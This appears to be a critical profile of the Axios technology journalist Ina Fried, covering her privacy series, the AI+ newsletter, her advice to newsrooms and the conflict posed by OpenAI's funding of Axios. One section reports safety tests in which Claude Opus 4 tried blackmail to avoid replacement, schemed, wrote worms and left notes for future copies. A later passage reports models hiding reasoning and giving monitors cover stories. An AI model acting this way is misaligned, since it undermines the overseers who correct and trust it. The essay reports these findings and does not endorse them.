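Her interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had a different problem because it was filmed before YouTube's worst week of the year. In Axios' *Exclusive interview* (2019), Pichai admitted that YouTube, which Google owns, was not "quite where we want to be" on harmful videos, and declined to give it a grade. By the time HBO showed the interview, YouTube had first cleared and then partly punished Steven Crowder, a conservative host who had repeatedly insulted a gay journalist at Vox, and viewers could not hear Pichai explain why. Fried questioned YouTube's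 own chief executive at the Code Conference the next day (Axios, 2019).

In November 2021, Fried interviewed IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, about a new quantum processor called Eagle, ahead of the company's planned announcement. Axios' *IBM achieves quantum computing breakthrough* (2021) opened with Krishna's claim that the chip could do work no traditional computer could do or even simulate. IBM had chosen the timing, as Microsoft and Apple had before it. In these years Fried also interviewed the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna about DNA editing, went to Denmark to see how Lego might make its bricks sustainable, and covered the Tokyo Olympics, which had no fans in the stands.

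### What the companies know about their users

Six weeks after the Cook interview, Fried began a series on its underlying question of what the large technology companies know about the people who use them. She later described her method in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *We read the AI fine print, so you don’t have to*. She starts with the privacy policy, which she sees as a measure of "how much land they're grabbing." Then she sends the company everyday situations and asks whether the policy would let it use the data in each one. She admitted that when she isn't reporting, she clicks yes like everybody else.

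Axios' *What Facebook knows about you* (2019) was most useful on what Facebook could see outside its own site. Facebook had told the British Parliament that 8.4 million web pages carried its Like button in one week of April 2018. The company could also estimate a phone's location from its IP address, even if the owner had denied it access to GPS. Axios' *What Amazon knows about you* (2019) reported that Amazon knew how far customers had read in each Kindle book and the address of everyone they had sent a present to.

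By June the series had also covered Tesla and the software company Intuit, according to 9to5Mac's *Privacy*. Fried then covered Apple. Axios' *What Apple knows about you* (2019) credited the company with collecting less data than its rivals, but warned that anyone who backed up messages to iCloud left a copy on Apple's servers. It also mentioned Google's payments again. Apple was about to start showing iPhone owners a map of where apps had tracked them in the background. In 2011, Allan and Warden had to write their own program to show people a similar map.

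The series also covered Fried's employer. Axios (2019) disclosed that it got information about readers from outside data providers and might tell advertisers the estimated income range of people who saw their ads. This disclosure was more useful than most ethics statements but not perfectly clear, because Axios promised that it did not track readers' location, then mentioned a line or two later that it collected their general location.

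Smart Brevity suits this subject because an account of what a company collects is a list. But many of the entries rest on the company's word. For example, Amazon's Eero routers handle traffic to every website a household visits, and Fried could only report that Eero said it did not collect or store that information. The Google article had better outside evidence from Douglas Schmidt of Vanderbilt University, who had found that Google's software sent the company plenty of data when the user was doing nothing. Google disputed parts of the study, and Schmidt told Axios that his main findings still stood.

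Fried has since repeated the series twice, both times to examine AI products. She had already predicted in March 2019, at the end of Axios' *What Google knows about you*, that Google would increasingly use its data to power AI services. At the time, Google used the data mostly to target advertising.

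## The turn to artificial intelligence from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Fried was writing mostly about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. In April 2023 she reported from the TED conference in Vancouver. Most people in the audience raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most did so again when asked whether it scared them, Axios reported on April 19.

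The speakers were just as divided. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had ChatGPT suggest a meal, generate an image of it, fill in a shopping list and tweet the list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants modern AI development shut down, said humanity would not get to learn from its mistakes with machines smarter than people. Yejin Choi, a professor at the University of Washington, argued that making models bigger would not by itself give them common sense or human values. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI works with the military, wanted the United States and its allies to put AI to military use before their adversaries did.

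The item gave each speaker a few lines. That was enough for Brockman's list, but readers learned what Yudkowsky feared and little about why. The best part covered two subjects the speakers had mostly skipped: jobs, and the chance that AI would help people who were already rich and powerful at everyone else's expense.

In June, Fried and her colleague Hope King reported on a rush to buy AI companies. Databricks, a data company, was paying $1.3 billion for a two-year-old start-up, or $21 million per employee. They advised buyers to be wary because, as Axios put it, "everyone these days says their company is an AI company." Fried had seen similar hype when she started at CNET, at a time when a company could lift its shares by mentioning a website.

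On July 14, 2023, Axios announced that Login would become Axios AI+ the following Monday because, Axios said, AI promised changes as deep as those the smartphone or the internet had brought. The newsletter would include Human Intelligence, an interview series; Prompt, which would review AI products; and Flash Point, on AI's collisions with politics, society and the economy. It would still cover new gadgets, social media and the power of the largest technology companies. Ryan Heath joined Fried as co-author.

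Fried wrote that she loved technology, but that covering it meant "tempering that enthusiasm with an awareness of its pitfalls." She said technology could isolate people as well as connect them, and could automate human biases. Naming a newsletter after a single technology was a bigger risk than any of Login's stories on 5G, and has turned out much better.

### Advice to newsrooms

In September 2023 the New York Times advertised for an editor to lead its newsroom's work on generative AI. Fried, who had just spoken on the subject at NLGJA's conference, wished the future editor luck and offered an eight-point memo, which Axios (2023) published on September 20.

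Fried first discussed using AI to write whole articles, which most publishers had tried first, and called it the most obvious use but not the best. The systems made mistakes, plagiarized and invented things, as several publishers, including her former employer CNET, had learned publicly. Even a system that got its facts right could not tell whether an interviewee was the leading expert, out of their depth or promoting an agenda. She made an exception for formulaic stories such as company earnings reports.

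She saw more promise in using AI for the rest of the job. She was using Otter.ai to record and transcribe her notes and to answer questions about them, and she expected AI to be able to find sources in her email soon. It could also look for patterns in an archive or public data. Illustration was another promising area, although visual journalists had raised ethical and copyright objections to the image systems.

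Fried wrote that newsrooms should experiment with AI privately, then be open with readers about whatever they adopted. She thought AI could help the news business, for instance by testing headlines, but would also let technology companies use journalism without sending readers to its publishers' sites. She expected misinformation to become harder to fight, which would increase the need for human reporters just as the business came under more pressure. Finally, she advised being ready to change one's mind, because "a bad use of AI today might make sense tomorrow." She had not seen another technology move so fast in more than 20 years of covering Silicon Valley.

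Her advice to use AI for tasks around the writing has held up best, as an example from Axios shows. *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how Robert Sanchez, who writes newsletters for two Colorado counties, reported a story on AI in policing. He had ChatGPT help draft a public records request, then ran the draft through a filter Axios had built to make a refusal less likely. When the documents came, he used ChatGPT to check whether the agency had sent everything. Three files were missing, and he had them by the end of the day.

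The warning about whole articles has dated more. CJR reported that Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, now rates AI above his whole staff at writing and editing. Yet in April Axios (2026) said that every piece it published still needed a human touch, and all the local bylines in Sanchez's newsletters are his own. Fried's point about credibility was always stronger than her point about errors, because it did not depend on how well AI wrote. But it has weakened now that a model can look up an interviewee's record in seconds.

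Axios has experimented with AI, though less gently than Fried recommended. VandeHei wrote in Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat* (2026) that the company had spent a year testing AI, mainly OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in every department and had given every employee access and instruction. At an OpenAI-hosted panel in March 2026, he said Axios had told its staff early on that they had no choice.

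### Reporting on the AI companies

Fried's report on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, shows how she handles a company's claims about safety. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had for the first time placed a model at the third level of its four-level risk scale, largely because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons. Fried's article focused mostly on another finding from testing.

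The testers told the model that another system was going to replace it and gave it fictional e-mails mentioning that an engineer was having an affair. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that the model tried several times to blackmail the engineer to avoid replacement, although it started with milder efforts. An outside group, Apollo Research, tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model the group had encountered. It had tried to write worms, like the MSBlast program Fried covered in 2003, and had left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

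Axios pressed Anthropic's executives about this at the company's developer conference. Jan Leike, who leads its safety work, said the behavior justified thorough testing but that "we ended up in a really good spot." Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that once models could threaten humanity, testing would not be enough, and their makers would have to understand how they worked well enough to be certain they would never cause harm. He added that models had not reached that threshold. Axios noted that even the companies building these systems could not fully explain them.

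That was a good way to treat Amodei's assurance, because it showed that nobody could yet meet his own condition for safety. The article was weaker on the tests. It did not say how often the model attempted blackmail, which readers needed to know to judge how worried to be. Apollo's findings came from Anthropic's own safety report, and readers had only the company's word that the finished model was safe.

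In January 2026 Fried interviewed Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, on stage at Axios's venue in Davos. Hassabis said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so fast to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Axios's *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He said that Google had "no plans" for advertisements in its own assistant, Gemini, and doubted how well they suited a product meant to work for its user. He argued that search was different because people who searched had made clear what they wanted.

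The write-up repeated this distinction without testing it. Google already earned its money from search advertising, so it could afford to wait, just as Apple could afford to support privacy rules when Fried interviewed Tim Cook. AI+ was no more critical of OpenAI when it covered the advertisements. Axios relayed the company's promises that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near topics such as health and politics.

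Hassabis also said in Davos that commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior," since business customers demanded guarantees about safety and security. Eleven months earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, he had told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and the United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported. Both views may be right, because customers can push companies to make reliable products even if rivalry between countries encourages haste. But the Davos article did not mention the earlier interview, which was the obvious thing to ask him about.

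In October 2026, Fried interviewed Bernadette Meehan, the new head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about who should pay for the material that AI models rely on. Meehan told her that Wikipedia's page views had fallen 8 percent in 2025. People increasingly got its information from AI systems without visiting the site, a trend Fried had warned newsrooms about in 2023.

Wikimedia charges large commercial users for fast, reliable access to its data, and its publicly named customers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Fried and Mills (2026) noted in *AI's rebellion phase*, the issue of AI+ that carried the interview, that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Fried also reported that Meehan had other customers she would not identify, so the two companies may still have been paying. Both companies declined to comment.

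Her other stories range widely. In eight days of March 2026, her Axios author page listed articles on OpenAI closing its video app Sora, Nvidia restarting production of a chip for sale in China, and how ready AI is to help people predict the results of the college basketball tournament. It also listed an exclusive report that OpenAI was betting on a fusion energy start-up backed by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

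AI+ also tries out products, sometimes playfully. An issue published by Axios in 2026 ended with a remembrance of a pet called Mouse, made by ChatGPT's new image model. Fried's newsroom memo gives a more practical account of how Otter.ai helped her, but not of how often it made mistakes. She examined AI products more closely when she revived her series on what technology companies know about their users. According to Masters of Scale, the series covered the privacy policies of consumer products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which set out what the companies may do with the information people give them.

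Madison Mills, who writes AI+ with Fried, reported Axios's most alarming AI exclusives of late 2026. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. She talked to more than two dozen sources for a November article. According to Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, the Axios newsletter that carried the article, many employees of the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some of the models hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. The threshold that Amodei had described in May 2025 as still ahead looked much closer.

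### The OpenAI deal

Since January 2025, OpenAI has been paying Axios, Fried's employer, under a three-year agreement. The money funded new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, all cities that Axios chose. The agreement also let ChatGPT answer questions with summaries and quotations from Axios stories, with credit and links, and let Axios build products with OpenAI's technology. Axios (2025) said that AI would help create, distribute and sell stories but would not report them.

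CJR found that the arrangement has since grown, with OpenAI now paying to start 13 local newsletters and giving Axios's staff free credits for its tools. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles. The companies will not say how much money is involved or whether Axios has given up the right to sue. In Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), VandeHei called the sum "significant" but said that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" and that Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms going if the funding stopped.

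Axios had good reasons to take OpenAI's money. It had laid off a tenth of its staff a few months earlier, and its local newsletters, with more than two million subscribers, still do not make a profit. But the funding creates a problem for Fried, who covers OpenAI. Even if the company asks for nothing in return, a reporter or editor may hesitate over a damaging story about it because colleagues' jobs depend on its money.

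VandeHei told CJR that the agreement does not mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write," he said. He added that readers could decide for themselves whether the coverage was biased, and that "the market will set the relationship." Some of Axios's coverage supports him. Axios has kept reporting on allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides, and its local reporters have covered fights over data centers in cities where OpenAI pays for the newsroom. Fried's exclusive on the fusion start-up, in which Altman had his own interest, was hardly favorable to OpenAI either.

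Axios mentions its deal with OpenAI only in articles about media deals. Most of its articles on OpenAI leave it out, so readers may not know to take the payments into account. An employee told CJR that this lack of disclosure had made some reporters uneasy. Fried's Wikimedia interview shows how narrow the rule is. The interview covered whether AI companies pay for the information they use and named OpenAI, but the newsletter version did not disclose that OpenAI pays Axios for the use of its information.

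Fried has worked to a higher standard of openness. At Recode she praised Swisher for being very clear about her ties, in 2019 she examined Axios's own collection of readers' data, and in her memo she told newsrooms to be open about how they used AI. Axios would meet that standard by adding a one-sentence disclosure to the end of each OpenAI story.

The conflict is also spreading beyond OpenAI. Peterson (2026) reported in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* that Axios was building news feeds for AI systems as a new source of revenue. If that works, any of the companies Fried covers could become a customer.

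### Her own views and current role

Fried has said little in her own name about how dangerous AI is. Her fullest statement is in the TED report, where she wrote that AI might help with problems from climate change to disease but would "inevitably be used for both good and bad," and that pointing to the good "won't, by itself, make any of its harms disappear." She has made no known statement on how governments should regulate AI or when it will overtake people. When Hassabis told her in Davos that artificial general intelligence, AI that outdoes people at a broad range of tasks, was five to ten years away, the article compared his estimate with shorter ones from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not include one of its own.

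Her bosses, VandeHei and Mike Allen, were less reserved in a column that ran beside Mills's November article. They told the press, the White House and Congress to believe AI executives who say they have built something they cannot fully control, and they wanted Congress to make AI its only short-term priority. The column gives only their own views, and its advice to "just believe them" fits poorly with Fried's habit of asking what a company's assurances are based on.

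She has been more forthcoming about AI and LGBTQ people, telling OutNW that it was important to point out the good and bad that technology had done in their lives, and the "risks and opportunities presented by new developments, especially AI." She did not give examples, though her worry about automated bias is an obvious one. At Recode, she had similarly said she would cover LGBT issues where they touched technology. She has gone further outside her reporting by starting the project Letters for Trans Kids. She said she did so because, as a journalist, she could not stop the legislation aimed at transgender people, but she wanted young people to know that many adults hoped to see them thrive.

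In March 2026 Fried's author page still listed her as chief technology correspondent, the job Axios hired her for in 2017. Heath's name is no longer on AI+, which Axios' *Sign up for free newsletters* credited to Fried, Madison Mills and Maria Curi in November 2026.
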